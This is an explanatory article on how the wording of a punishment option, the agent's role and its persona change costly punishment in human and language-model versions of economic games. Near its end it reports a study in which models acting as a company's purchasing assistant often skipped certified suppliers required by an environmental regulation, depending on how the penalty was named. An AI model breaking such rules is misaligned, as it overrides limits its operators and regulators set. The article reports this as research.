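# How wording, roles and personas change the punishment choices of language-model agents

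## Setting up the punishment game

In the third-party punishment game, an experiment from behavioural economics, an observer sees one player divide money with another and may pay to reduce the divider's earnings. Researchers use it to test whether people will give up their own money to enforce a standard of fair sharing when they have no stake in the outcome. Since at least 2025 they have also run it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text in reply to written instructions (the prompt). A model playing the game is called an agent.

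A language model in a punishment game has only its prompt and its training to draw on, whereas a person in a laboratory has other people around, real money at stake and a lifetime of reacting to selfishness. The prompt's writer therefore has to choose a word for the punishing option, a role for the agent and perhaps a persona. These choices may change how often the agent pays to punish, even if the game's payoffs stay the same. If they do, it is unclear what the test has measured.

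### The original experiment

Most later work copies the three-player version of the game from *Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004).

1. The divider starts with 100 points, the recipient with nothing and the observer with 50.
2. The divider gives the recipient 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 points. The recipient has no say.
3. The observer may spend any part of the 50 points on reducing the divider's earnings. Each point spent removes 3 points from the divider, and nobody receives the points removed.

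If the divider gives *m* points and the observer spends *s*, the divider ends with 100 − *m* − 3*s*, the recipient with *m* and the observer with 50 − *s*. For example, if the divider keeps all 100 points and the observer spends 10, the divider loses 30, and the final earnings are 70 for the divider, 0 for the recipient and 40 for the observer. If the observer had spent nothing, the earnings would have been 100, 0 and 50.

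The players are anonymous and play once, so an observer who spends points loses money and cannot gain a reputation or future favours in return. An observer who cared only about money would never spend any. Yet Fehr and Fischbacher report that almost two-thirds of the observers in the experiment punished unfair divisions, with roughly 60% punishing at each separate transfer below 50. Only 22 people played the observer, so the 60% figure represents about 13 people.

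Observers also spent more the less the divider gave, at about 0.28 points for every point by which the transfer fell short of 50. They spent 14 points on average on a divider who gave nothing, which took away 42, and almost nothing when the split was close to equal. *Quantitative determination of the level of cooperation in the presence of punishment* models the same pattern with expected punishment proportional to the gap between the divider's and the recipient's shares. Putting the measured slope into the payoff formula gives the divider an expected 100 − *m* − 3 × 0.28 × (50 − *m*), or 58 − 0.16*m*. With one observer punishing, a divider who keeps everything therefore ends up with about 58 points on average, compared with 100 without punishment and 50 from sharing equally.

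Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) never used "punish" or "sanction" with their participants, and instead told observers that they could assign "deduction points". Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, describe avoiding such words as standard protocol, and they also left out role names such as "dictator" and "punisher". This is meant to prevent demand effects, which arise when participants work out what the experimenter seems to want and do it. The best-known human figure for this game therefore comes from instructions about deducting points, so it is not directly comparable with a model's answers to a prompt that says "punish".

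### How firm the human baseline is

Two features of the design could have affected how much observers punished. Observers decided in advance how they would respond to every possible transfer, which economists call the strategy method, and people might respond differently to a hypothetical selfish transfer than to a real one. Observers also held fewer points than a selfish divider, so they might have punished out of envy. Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand (2015), in *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment*, varied both features and found that neither significantly changed punishment. Punishment correlated with anger ratings but not with envy ratings.

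*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review, describes results from 15 small-scale societies. Some third-party punishment occurred in all of them, and it declined as offers rose from zero towards half, though the amount varied a lot between societies.

The 60% figure is less certain. In Alam and Rai's repeated game over $20, observers who got no bonus for punishing removed money from 51% of dividers who kept everything and from 8% of those who split equally. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had 2,010 people from representative British and American samples play six games in which they could pay to reduce another player's payoff. The most common pattern was never to punish, which was true of 42% of the British participants and 45% of the Americans. Among those who did punish, a motive to level the payoffs fitted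 their choices better than a motive to change the other player's behaviour. Eric Pedersen's team found that people on average do not selflessly punish those who mistreat strangers, except under very specific laboratory conditions, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *humans might not be altruistic avengers after all study finds* (2018).

People punish unequal divisions more than equal ones, and very unequal divisions most. This pattern is a more dependable human result than the 60% figure, so it would be a mistake to call a model "human-like" because its result is near 60%.

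### Punishment by victims and by group members

Much of the evidence on wording comes from two neighbouring games, and the punisher stands in a different place in each.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses typical rules, in which the proposer divides 100 tokens and a rejection leaves both players with zero. Rejection is punishment by the victim, and it is all-or-nothing. Rejecting an offer of 10 costs the responder 10 tokens and the proposer 90, or 9 for each token the responder gives up. Rejecting an offer of 40 costs the responder 40 and the proposer 60, or only 1.5 per token. Each token given up therefore takes more from the proposer when the offer is less fair, whereas in Fehr and Fischbacher's game each point spent on punishment always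 takes away 3.

Victims also punish more heavily than outsiders do. In a separate experiment with 92 people, Fehr and Fischbacher let recipients punish either their own divider or the divider of another group, at the same price. For every 10 points by which the transfer fell short of an equal split, victims spent about 4.5 points and outsiders about 2.1. Only punishment by victims was enough to make selfishness unprofitable. A rejection in the ultimatum game can be revenge, so a high rejection rate is weak evidence that the same agent would pay to defend a stranger.

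In the public goods game, each of *n* group members holds an endowment of points and decides how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total by a factor *b*, greater than 1 but smaller than *n*, and divides the result equally among the members. Each contributed point returns only *b*/*n* of a point to the contributor, so each member does best by contributing nothing while the others contribute. With an endowment of 20 points and *b* = 2, everyone ends with 20 points if nobody contributes and 40 if everybody contributes everything.

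In the punishment version a second stage follows, in which members see one another's contributions and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Social norms and human cooperation*, a review also from 2004, describe what this does to people. Without the second stage, contributions started at about half the endowment and dwindled over ten rounds; once members could punish, contributions climbed to almost 100%. The punisher here has lost money to the free rider, and in a stable group may get some of it back when the free rider reforms. (That motive seems to be a minor one in people, since groups whose members never meet twice punish about as much.)

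Studies of this game often report contributions but not punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that adding a punishment stage did not increase cooperation among its agents at any model size tested. This result reflects how agents respond to the option and the threat of punishment, not how often they punish. An agent could punish often while contributions stayed flat, or never punish in a group that contributes generously.

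### One set of payoffs, three descriptions

*Framing* means any change in how a game is described that leaves its actions and payoffs the same. Two descriptions are *payoff-equivalent* if every choice gives every player the same earnings under both. The table gives three payoff-equivalent descriptions of the worked case when the divider (Player A) has kept all 100 points.

| Label | Text of the option | Divider | Recipient | Observer |
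|---|---|---|---|---|
| punish | Spend 10 points to punish Player A. Player A loses 30 points. | 70 | 0 | 40 |
| deduct | Spend 10 points to deduct points from Player A. Player A loses 30 points. | 70 | 0 | 40 |
| remove points | Spend 10 points to remove points from Player A. Player A loses 30 points. | 70 | 0 | 40 |
| (the same alternative in all three) | Spend nothing. Player A loses nothing. | 100 | 0 | 50 |

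The second sentence of each option is needed because without it the agent would have to guess the size of the loss in the "punish" version, and the three versions would differ in information as well as wording. Each version should also keep the same rule about how much the divider can lose, since dropping it changes the game. An observer with 50 points could in principle remove 150 from a divider who has 100. Fehr and Fischbacher made participants pay any losses, while *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, which gave the divider 10 points and the observer 5, did not let the observer take more than the divider had.

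Published versions of the game for language models have very different payoffs. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), two virtual players divide $30 and the agent chooses between "accept", which implements the division and pays the agent $10, and "punish". In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), all three players start with 100 points, and the agent either pays 6 points to remove 30 from a player (1 point for every 5 removed) or does nothing. The second design avoids the word "punish", and its other option is "does nothing" rather than "accept", which sounds like approval. But it also makes punishing cheaper than in the 2004 original. If a model punished more in one design than in the other, it would be impossible to tell which difference was responsible.

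### What a prompt writer can change

The *label* is the word or phrase that names the punishment option, such as "punish", "deduct" or "remove points". A label can also appear elsewhere in the prompt. In the two-player prompt from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, the options refer to removing points, but the heading for that stage of the game is "Penalty phase".

The *role* is whether the prompt makes the agent a judge, an observer or an affected player. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* describes its participants as "third-party judges". A judge and an observer can face the same payoffs, but people expect a judge to pass judgment. Making the agent an affected player usually changes its own payoffs as well as the framing.

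A *persona* is a character the prompt tells the model to adopt, with traits, demographics or values. A prompt can cast the agent as an observer (its role) who is also a thrifty retired teacher (its persona), and either can change without the other. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o punished 100% of the time until the researchers gave them distinct personas. Without those personas, they punished every time even at a sampling temperature of 1.0, a fairly high setting for the randomness in a model's answers.

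Preceding questions are those the agent must answer before it chooses. In *Outraged AI* (2025), people and models played 60 rounds of the game and reported their emotional reaction to how the recipient had fared. A designer who wants such a report must decide whether to ask for it before the choice, when it could influence what the agent chooses, or after. The answer format is the form the choice takes, such as a yes or no, a lettered option, or a number of points.

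Finally, a *paraphrase* changes the surrounding text but keeps the label, the role and the payoffs the same. For example, "You see how Player A divides the points" might become "Player A's division is shown to you". Paraphrases provide a baseline for judging the effects of other changes. If the punishment rate differs by ten percentage points between two paraphrases, a ten-point difference between "punish" and "deduct" is not evidence that those words have a special effect.

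### Rate, severity and target

"The model punished more" can mean several things. The *punishment rate* is the share of choices in which the agent pays to reduce another player's earnings. *Severity* is how much it takes away when it punishes. *Choice of target* is whether it punishes selfish players, generous ones or both.

Another of Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, which their review also reports, shows how much these measures can differ. Two players each held 10 points and could keep them or pass them to the other, in which case the points tripled. This is a prisoner's dilemma because both gain if both pass, but each does better by keeping. Among 24 observers, 45.8% punished a player who kept the points while the partner passed, and 20.8% punished a player who kept them when the partner did too. The rate roughly halved, but average spending fell much further, from 3.35 points to 0.58,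 because the observers who still punished also spent less, about 2.8 points each instead of 7.3. Observers mostly targeted players who kept their points, and at most 8.3% punished a player who had passed them.

A prompt that offers only "punish" or "accept" measures how often an agent punishes, but not how severely. If there is only one possible target, it can show discrimination only if the agent sees both fair and unfair divisions. Alam and Rai's comparison of 51% with 8% is therefore much more informative than the 51% alone. In a public goods game, the agent can choose among several targets. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* reports that its 32-billion-parameter model directed punishment at low contributors, but treats this as a secondary observation because the results did not support a firm conclusion about how model size affects targeting.

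Another problem is that no label can lower a punishment rate of 0% or raise one of 100%. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never bought punishment in any run of a public goods game. The GPT-4o agents without personas had a rate of 100%.

### If only the words change

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent punishes a divider who keeps everything in 80 of 100 runs when the option is called "punish", and in 50 of 100 when it is called "remove points". Both versions use the payoffs in the table, and paraphrases barely change either figure. What did the test measure?

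One possible explanation is a *fairness principle*, a standard for how money should be divided that guides choices in the same way however the game is described. An agent acting only on this principle would have punished about equally often under both labels, because the division and the price of punishing were the same. The other is a *learned association*, a link between words and responses picked up in training that drives a choice regardless of the payoffs. The 30-point gap is evidence against the fairness principle as a full explanation of the agent's behaviour. We cannot tell from the gap which of the two rates is closer to any principle the agent may have, or whether it has one. Human choices can also shift with wording.

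Equal punishment rates across labels would not show that an agent is responding to fairness either. An agent that pays to punish every divider, including those who split the money equally, has a punishment rate of 100% under every label.

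## Wording the punishment option: effects on people

Changing how a costly act is described can about double the number of people who choose it. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2017), in *Costly Punishment in the Ultimatum Game Evokes Moral Concern*, showed this with an unfair offer in the ultimatum game. The proposer keeps $75 of $100 and offers the responder $25. If the responder turns the offer down, the responder loses $25 and the proposer loses $75, three times as much. The researchers could therefore describe the same choice in two ways.

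- *Rejection*: the responder accepts the offer or rejects it.
- *Reduction*: the responder may pay the $25 to reduce the other player's payoff by three times as much.

Under both descriptions, the players end with either $25 and $75 or nothing, so the descriptions are payoff-equivalent. A threefold reduction matches rejection only for this offer, because the ratio of the two players' losses from rejection changes with the offer.

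### Rejecting an offer or reducing a payoff

Three experiments with American workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk compared the two descriptions. Each person saw only one of them.

| Stakes | People who chose | Rejected | Paid to reduce | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100, hypothetical | 392 | 41% | 20% | < .001 |
| $2, paid | 168 | 39% | 24% | .028 |
| $100, hypothetical, reworded | 198 | 32% | 20% | .053 |

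Pooling the three gives about 38% against 21%. In the paid experiment, every responder faced a proposer who kept $1.50 and gave them $0.50. This was the only division proposers could make, but responders did not know that when they chose.

Participants in the first two experiments picked a reason for their choice from a list. None of the 155 people who accepted the offer said their choice was the morally right thing to do. Among those who declined to pay for a reduction, 26% gave this reason in the hypothetical experiment and 31% in the paid one. With hypothetical money, 59% of those who paid for a reduction said they wanted to punish, compared with 22% of those who rejected the offer. With real money, the figures were 58% and 38%. People who rejected the offer more often said they wanted to be fair.

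A reason given after a choice may be an excuse for it, so Eriksson and colleagues also questioned people who had made no choice. They asked 200 of them why someone would act this way. For reduction, 66% answered anger and a wish to punish, compared with 37% for rejection. Another 200 rated how morally right the act would be, from 1 (definitely not right) to 5 (definitely right). The median was 2 for reduction and 3, the neutral midpoint, for rejection. People thus saw reduction as punishment more often than rejection, approved of it less and used it less.

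### The word "lose"

In the first two experiments, the rejection text said that the players would "not receive" the money, whereas the reduction text said that they would "lose" it. People tend to dislike a loss more than missing an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion, so some participants might have avoided reduction only because of the word "lose". Anyone who rewrites a prompt could introduce the same flaw.

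In the third experiment, the researchers changed the rejection text so that both players would "lose the money" there too. The share who rejected was 32% instead of 41%, while the share who paid to reduce stayed at 20%. This would be expected if "lose" had produced part of the original gap, but with only about 100 people per version, a nine-point drop could easily be chance. The small groups also explain the borderline *p*-value, because an experiment of this size would detect a true gap of 12 points only about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap is roughly 0 to 24 points. The wording effect probably remains after the correction, but its size is much less certain than the original 41% against 20% suggests.

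This experiment also asked everyone for reasons on both sides, whichever option they had chosen, and added "It is not my role to mete out punishment" to the earlier list of reasons. This was the main reason against reduction for 14% of people and against rejection for 5%. "It seems morally wrong" was the main reason for 19% and 4%, respectively. So some people hold back because they doubt their standing to punish, as well as because they object to the harm. A third-party observer, whom the divider has not wronged, might doubt their standing more than a responder does, but these experiments had no observers.

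The two texts still differed in other ways. The alternative to rejecting was to "accept", which sounds like agreement, while the alternative to reducing was to do nothing. The reduction text also told participants that they had already earned their $25, whereas in the rejection text the money was still on offer. Because the experiments compared whole descriptions, the gap can't be attributed to a single word.

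These results give no direct evidence on how the effects of "punish" and "deduct" compare. Neither description used "punish" for the option; the word appeared only in questions about motives and interpretation. "Reduce the other player's payoff" is much closer to "deduct" or "remove points". Two-thirds of readers still took it for punishment, so avoiding the word does not hide the idea. Calling the option "punish" might change little for those readers. It might also deter people who dislike the thought of punishing, or encourage people who take the word as a hint that the other player deserves it.

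### Naming the offence

Other words in the instructions can affect punishment even when the punishment option's label stays the same. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) gave everyone a button marked "Punishment" but changed the names of the acts that people might punish. One group chose between "I cooperate" and "I cheat", and the other between "A" and "B".

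If both players cooperated, each gained 10 cents, and if both defected, neither gained anything. If only one defected, that player gained 20 cents and the other lost 10. After each round, the participant could spend up to 9 cents, and the partner lost 10 cents for each cent spent. Each of the 98 participants played 20 rounds, with a new partner every time. Participants learned only at the end that the partners were a computer program that cooperated in half the rounds.

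The researchers wanted to know whether moral words make people punish wrongdoing or just punish more. They assumed that nobody has a specific reason to punish after both players have cooperated, so they treated the punishment rate in that situation as a general bias, *b*. If *P* is the probability of punishing a partner specifically for cheating a cooperator, the total rate of punishing such partners is

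*r* = *P* + (1 − *P*) × *b*, and so *P* = (*r* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

In an invented example, a participant punishes 60% of partners who cheated a cooperator and 10% of partners after mutual cooperation, so *P* is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. A label would raise *b* if it made people punish everyone more, and *P* if it made them respond more to cheating.

The moral labels raised *P* (*p* < .001) and had no detectable effect on *b*. They also made participants who had defected more likely to punish partners who had also defected, which Mieth and colleagues call hypocritical punishment (*p* = .023). They did not detectably change how often defectors punished cooperators. A second experiment, with 93 people and partners who could punish back, produced the same pattern. In that experiment the moral labels also increased cooperation, which they had not done in the first, where partners could not punish.

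These effects are small. The effect on punishing someone who had cheated a cooperator was *w* = 0.11 in the first experiment and 0.06 in the second, where 0.1 is conventionally considered small. The tests also treated each person's 20 choices as independent observations. Because one person's choices tend to be similar, the *p*-values are probably too low. The whole pattern appeared again in new participants, which is better evidence than any single *p*-value.

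Participants here were punishing partners who had taken money from them, so the result may not fully apply to an unaffected observer. It does identify a second place where wording can enter a third-party test, the description of what the player did. A researcher could write "Player A kept all 100 points" or "Player A cheated Player B" above the same "deduct" option with the same payoffs. Words milder than "cheated" may be enough to affect punishment. Mieth and colleagues cite an ultimatum experiment by Marchetti's team in which calling the proposer "selfish" raised the rejection rate.

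### Giving and taking

Not every rewording changes punishment detectably. In a public goods game, an experimenter can give players tokens and ask how many they will contribute to a common project, or put all the tokens in the project and ask how many they will take out. Drouvelis's (2009) doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, *Essays on framing, free riding, and punishment*, compared the two versions in groups of three and found no detectable difference in punishment. Cubitt, Drouvelis and Gächter (2010) published the work as an article, *Framing and free riding*.

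Each member controlled 20 tokens. Under either description, a member who ended with *g* tokens in the project earned 20 − *g* plus half of the group's total there. In the punishment stage, members could assign up to five points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 unit of the experiment's currency and the target 2 units. The groups played only once.

Comparing total punishment between the two descriptions could mislead, because wording can change contributions and therefore how much there is to punish. Drouvelis therefore asked how many points a member assigned for a given shortfall, the number of tokens by which the target contributed less than the punisher. In a regression that allowed for the many cases of zero punishment, each token of shortfall went with 0.79 more points when members gave. The estimate was only 0.007 points lower when members took. Cubitt and colleagues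 conclude that, for a given pattern of contributions, punishment does not depend on the give/take wording.

The data don't support so strong a conclusion. Only 81 people had the chance to punish, and the standard error of the difference in slopes was 0.497, so the 95% interval around −0.007 runs from about −0.98 to 0.97. The data are compatible with the taking frame more than doubling the response to free riding or eliminating it. The experiment found no effect but could have missed a large one. Mieth and colleagues do cite an older give/take experiment, by McCusker and Carnevale, that also found no effect on punishment.

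Moral judgments also changed with the same wording. In a questionnaire study in the thesis, people rated a free rider in imaginary versions of the game. They condemned failing to contribute more strongly than withdrawing, although the consequences were identical. Drouvelis had expected punishment to follow these ratings but found no sign that it did. Asking an agent how wrong a division was therefore doesn't measure whether it will pay to punish the divider, and a label could affect one answer without affecting the other.

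### How large an effect to expect

A sharing game gives a useful upper figure for how much one word can change people's choices. Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, had 567 participants choose between 50 cents for themselves and 50 cents for a stranger. Each of six versions of the instructions used a different word to label the options, for example "steal" and "don't steal", or "boost" and "don't boost". The share who let the stranger have the money ranged from 5.0% with "boost" to 29.5% with "steal". The order of the two options made no significant difference.

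Most of that range comes from one extreme word, "steal", which differed significantly from all five of the others. "Give" and "take" did not differ significantly from each other. "Punish", "deduct" and "remove points" are all less loaded than "steal", so in people they would probably produce a gap smaller than nearly 25 points. The gaps of 12 to 21 points between rejecting and reducing are a closer comparison, but those descriptions differed in more than the label.

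The direction of an effect is harder to predict than its size. The reduction frame lowered punishment by drawing attention to the harm done by the punisher, while moral labels raised punishment by drawing attention to the harm done by the other player. The word "punish" could raise or lower punishment, because it suggests both that the observer is about to hurt someone and that this person has done wrong. The direction also varies for contributions. In Drouvelis's review of give/take experiments, economists mostly found more cooperation when people gave, but some well-known psychological experiments showed more when people took. A tester should therefore look for a difference in either direction, and should not treat a result in the expected direction as confirmation that the test works.

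In the third-party game, wording can't affect the observer's choice by changing what they expect others to do, because the observer decides after the division is complete. A label can have that effect when players move at the same time, and Capraro and Vanzo report evidence that the effect of a game's name on cooperation disappears when players move in turn. The responders in Eriksson and colleagues' experiments also decided with nothing left to predict, yet the wording still changed their choices. Capraro and Vanzo, like Eriksson and colleagues, suggest instead that words change how right or wrong an act seems.

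A label can also imply that the target will know they were punished. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* describes an experiment by Crockett's team in which people punished more often and more harshly if the target would learn that the loss was a punishment. "Punish Player A" suggests that Player A will know, while "remove points from Player A" leaves this unclear. Unless both versions state what Player A will be told, a difference in punishment between them might come from what people assume Player A will learn.

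### Why no wording is neutral

Economists usually try to avoid these problems with neutral language. People responded differently to "rejection" and "reduction", even though researchers regard both wordings as neutral and use them as standard, the first in ultimatum games and the second in public goods games with punishment. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that experimenters should choose a frame deliberately instead of striving for neutral language.

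Labelling the options with letters or numbers does not solve this problem. Mieth and colleagues point out that participants who receive no interpretation may invent their own, which may differ from the researcher's to an unknown degree. A player who reads "Option B" instead of "cheat" can still think of the choice as cheating, or as shrewd business. Neutral labels are therefore another form of wording, and the experimenter knows less about how they affect the reader.

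A tester who uses "deduct" or "remove points" as a control therefore measures the agent's punishment rate under that label, not a rate free of bias. To compare people with a model, a tester needs to give both the same text, including the name of the punishment option, the description of the divider's act and the name of the alternative to punishing.

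## Wording the punishment option: effects on language models

Only one published experiment appears to have changed the name of a costly punishment for language models while keeping its payoffs the same. It comes from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a June 2026 working draft by Po Han Teo. Teo's agents played a public goods game in which the prompt called the same sanction "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or "points". Teo found no consistent ordering of the labels and concluded that the words do not explain the agents' behaviour. But agents built on the same model contributed up to 4.8 tokens more out of 20 under one label than under another.

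The draft reports contributions for each label but not punishment rates, so it can't show whether agents pay to punish more often when the option is called "punish".

### Four names for one sanction

The agents ran on Qwen 2.5, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2024. Teo compared the labels on four model sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (1.5B to 32B). Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts.

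Four agents played for ten rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every agent. Each agent then saw what the others had put in and could assign each of them 0 to 10 units of the sanction. The four prompts for this second decision differed as follows.

| Label | What the agent may do | What it assigns | What the others will not know |
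|---|---|---|---|
| punishment | punish any of them | punishment points | who punished them |
| deduction | deduct from any of them | deduction points | who deducted from them |
| fee | charge any of them | fees | who charged them |
| points | assign points to any of them | points | who assigned points to them |

All four prompts then stated that each unit costs the agent 1 token and removes 3 tokens from the other member, so the payoffs are the same in every version. The label appears as a verb, as a noun and again in the sentence about anonymity, so the test compares small sets of words rather than single words. Every version uses the word "removes", so even the mildest one mentions a loss.

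The published prompts for the *contribution* decision include the rules of the pot, the earlier contributions and the agent's own earnings, but not the sanction or its name. If the agents saw only this text, a label could affect contributions only by changing how many units agents assigned, or to whom, and therefore the earnings they saw in the next round. It could not affect first-round contributions.

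This may also help explain why the punishment stage failed to raise contributions, since the threat of punishment cannot deter an agent that has not read about it. People in the comparable experiments know from the start that others can punish them, and Teo cites a rise of about 12 tokens in their final-round contributions.

### Contributions under each label

The table shows the average contribution in the final round, out of 20 tokens. All the agents ran on instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow instructions.

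| Model size | No punishment stage | "punishment" | "deduction" | "fee" | "points" | Highest label minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 11.08 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 1.74 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 12.57 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 3.46 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.70 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 4.78 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.98 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 2.49 |

Teo concludes from these figures that contributions do not follow the emotional harshness of the words, and that they fall after the punishment stage is added because punishing is expensive, whatever the prompt calls it.

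The figures support the first conclusion. "Punishment" is the harshest of the four words, yet contributions were highest under that wording at three of the four model sizes. Contributions under "punishment" and "deduction" differed by 1.02 tokens at 7B and by less than half a token at the other sizes. This suggests that the choice between "punish" and "deduct" made little difference to contributions in this game, though agents could still have punished at different rates.

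The second conclusion does not follow. Teo's main figures for the effect of the punishment stage are identical to the "deduction" column at all four model sizes, so they describe only that label. At 14B, adding the stage lowered contributions by 2.18 tokens under "deduction", 1.77 under "punishment", 4.74 under "fee" and 6.55 under "points". At 32B, the drop was 0.03 tokens under "punishment" and 2.52 under "fee". At 7B, adding the stage raised contributions by 0.47 tokens under "fee". The sanction cost 1 token and removed 3 in every case, so these amounts cannot explain why the effects differ.

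### "No consistent ordering" and "no effect"

A label has an effect if changing it alters what a particular model does. Labels can have effects without having a consistent ordering, which requires the same words to raise or lower contributions in every model.

At 7B, agents contributed 2.44 tokens more when the punishment option was called a "fee" than when it was called a "deduction", while at 14B they contributed 2.56 tokens less. The two differences average −0.06, so pooling the two sizes would make the words look interchangeable. But a tester usually runs one model, and for either of these models the choice of word was associated with a gap of about 2.5 tokens.

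The gap at 1.5B could easily be noise, but the 4.78-token gap at 14B is hard to attribute to chance. The draft gives no confidence intervals for these gaps, so this judgment rests on a rough calculation. It assumes that each figure is an average over 24 groups, the study's usual number, and allows for the gap being between the highest and lowest of four figures. For the 14B gap to be ordinary chance, the standard deviation of the groups' averages would have to exceed about 6 tokens, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 20. At 1.5B, a standard deviation of a little over 2 tokens would be enough.

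A reader who attributes the 14B gap to chance must also attribute the punishment stage's effect at that size to chance, because that effect is less than half as large. Better evidence that the stage has an effect is that contributions fell at all six model sizes Teo tested with the "deduction" wording, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. If the stage had no effect, contributions would move in the same direction at all six sizes only about 3% of the time.

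The labels show a similar pattern, with "punishment" first and "deduction" second at 1.5B, 14B and 32B. If the labels were interchangeable, some pair would take the top two places in the same order at three or more sizes about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that percentage suggests, because nobody predicted the pattern and searching a table of results can turn up unusual patterns by chance. It would be worth testing in a new experiment.

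### What else could have produced the gaps

"Assign points" is an odd name for a sanction because teachers and game shows assign points as a reward. An agent could read the phrase that way despite the sentence about removing tokens. It would then assign points to the members who had contributed most, and they would lose tokens for their generosity. The low contributions under "points" at 14B fit this explanation, but other mechanisms would fit them too. Testing it would require data on whom the agents targeted under each label.

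The draft does not break targeting down in this way, but it does show that agents often punished the wrong people. Teo measured how much a member's punishment changed with each extra token they contributed. This slope was 0.62 at 1.5B, 0.54 at 7B and 0.41 at 14B, so higher contributors lost more. People in some societies also punish high contributors. At 32B the slope was −0.25, so lower contributors lost more.

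Teo states in one place that this targeting does not result from the sanction's wording, and in another that the slope changed substantially across wordings. If the second statement is right, the wording affected sanctioning itself, which matters more for a fairness test than any change in contributions. An agent that spends 5 tokens punishing free riders under one wording and 5 tokens punishing generous members under another enforces opposite standards, even though its punishment rate and severity are the same.

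Failed answers are another possible cause. The agents replied in free text, and a program extracted the numbers. When it found none, it recorded a punishment of zero. Teo therefore treats the measured amounts of punishment as a lower bound and argues that the targeting slope should not suffer much. A comparison between labels needs a stronger assurance, because failures must also be about equally common under each label. Suppose a small model tended to answer the "fee" prompt with a sentence about fair charges instead of numbers. Its agents would seem to punish less under "fee". The false zeros would probably also enter the game itself, since nobody would lose tokens, and could change later contributions. The draft does not give failure rates by label. (How to handle such answers is a matter for the analysis plan.)

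The experiment also covers only one family of models, now two years old, and nobody else appears to have repeated it. It gives testers good reason not to assume that labels are interchangeable, but it is poor evidence about which labels raise or lower punishment, and by how much.

### Turning the game into a community project

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader rewording, with mixed results, in a public goods game that seven agents played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joined one of two groups. Only members of the sanctioning group could reward or punish one another after contributing. A punishment token cost the sender 1 token and removed 3 from the recipient, as in Teo's game, while a reward token cost 1 and added 1.

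The original prompt described the rules in the dry style of a laboratory experiment. The alternative prompt presented the game as a "community project", called contributions "investments", and named the two groups the "Independent Group" and the "Accountable Group". The payoffs did not change. The researchers tried this version on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

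| Share of agents' choices | Original prompt | Community prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini: joined the sanctioning group | 28.0% | 28.6% |
| o1-mini: free-rode (contributed 5 tokens or fewer out of 20) | 69.3% | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: joined the sanctioning group | 99.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: free-rode | 0% | 0% |

With the new wording, o1-mini's rate of free riding fell by nearly 24 percentage points, a large change for a rewording. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the wording did not significantly alter the models' core behaviour, and o1-mini did still free-ride far more than Llama. None of the six variations that changed the payoffs, such as doubling the endowment or tripling the cost of punishment, moved o1-mini's free riding as far from the original figure as the community prompt did. Llama's results provide little evidence about the effect of wording,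 because it was already close to the maximum on both measures.

Each of these variations, including the community prompt, had only one run, while the result for the original is an average of five. A run contains 105 choices by seven agents, but the agents respond to one another, so a run that starts cooperatively may stay that way. Chance could therefore explain much of the 24-point fall, as well as the apparent stability of o1-mini's choice of group. In the six payoff variations, the share of choices for the sanctioning group ranged from 12.4% to 50.5%.

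Even if this difference is reliable, the punishment label can't explain it, because both prompts used the term "punishment tokens". The community version also told agents that their success depended on how well the group collaborated and that punishment was for members who did not invest enough. Either statement might lead an agent to contribute more. The comparison does show that wording can change cooperation while barely changing agents' choice of a sanctioning group, so one can't be used as a measure of the other.

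Joining a group that allows punishment is also different from punishing. The researchers did not report how often agents punished under the community prompt. Under the original prompt, every model gave out more rewards than punishments, with between 0.00 (GPT-4o) and 0.88 punishments per reward, compared with 1.66 in the human experiment that inspired the design. If a prompt offers rewards next to punishment, a model may hardly punish at all, which leaves little punishment for the option's label to affect.

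### Wording tests on newer models

No published test on the models of 2026 appears to vary the name of a punishment that the agent can impose. The nearest experiment changes the name of a penalty that the agent might suffer. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered large purchases, but the certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. The prompt gave the chance of an audit and the amount the company would pay if caught. The researchers called this payment a "fine", "penalty", "fee", "charge" or "surcharge".

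With a payment of $4,800 and a "possible" audit, Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier in the following share of runs:

- fine: 64%
- surcharge: 60%
- penalty: 48%
- fee: 44%
- charge: 28%

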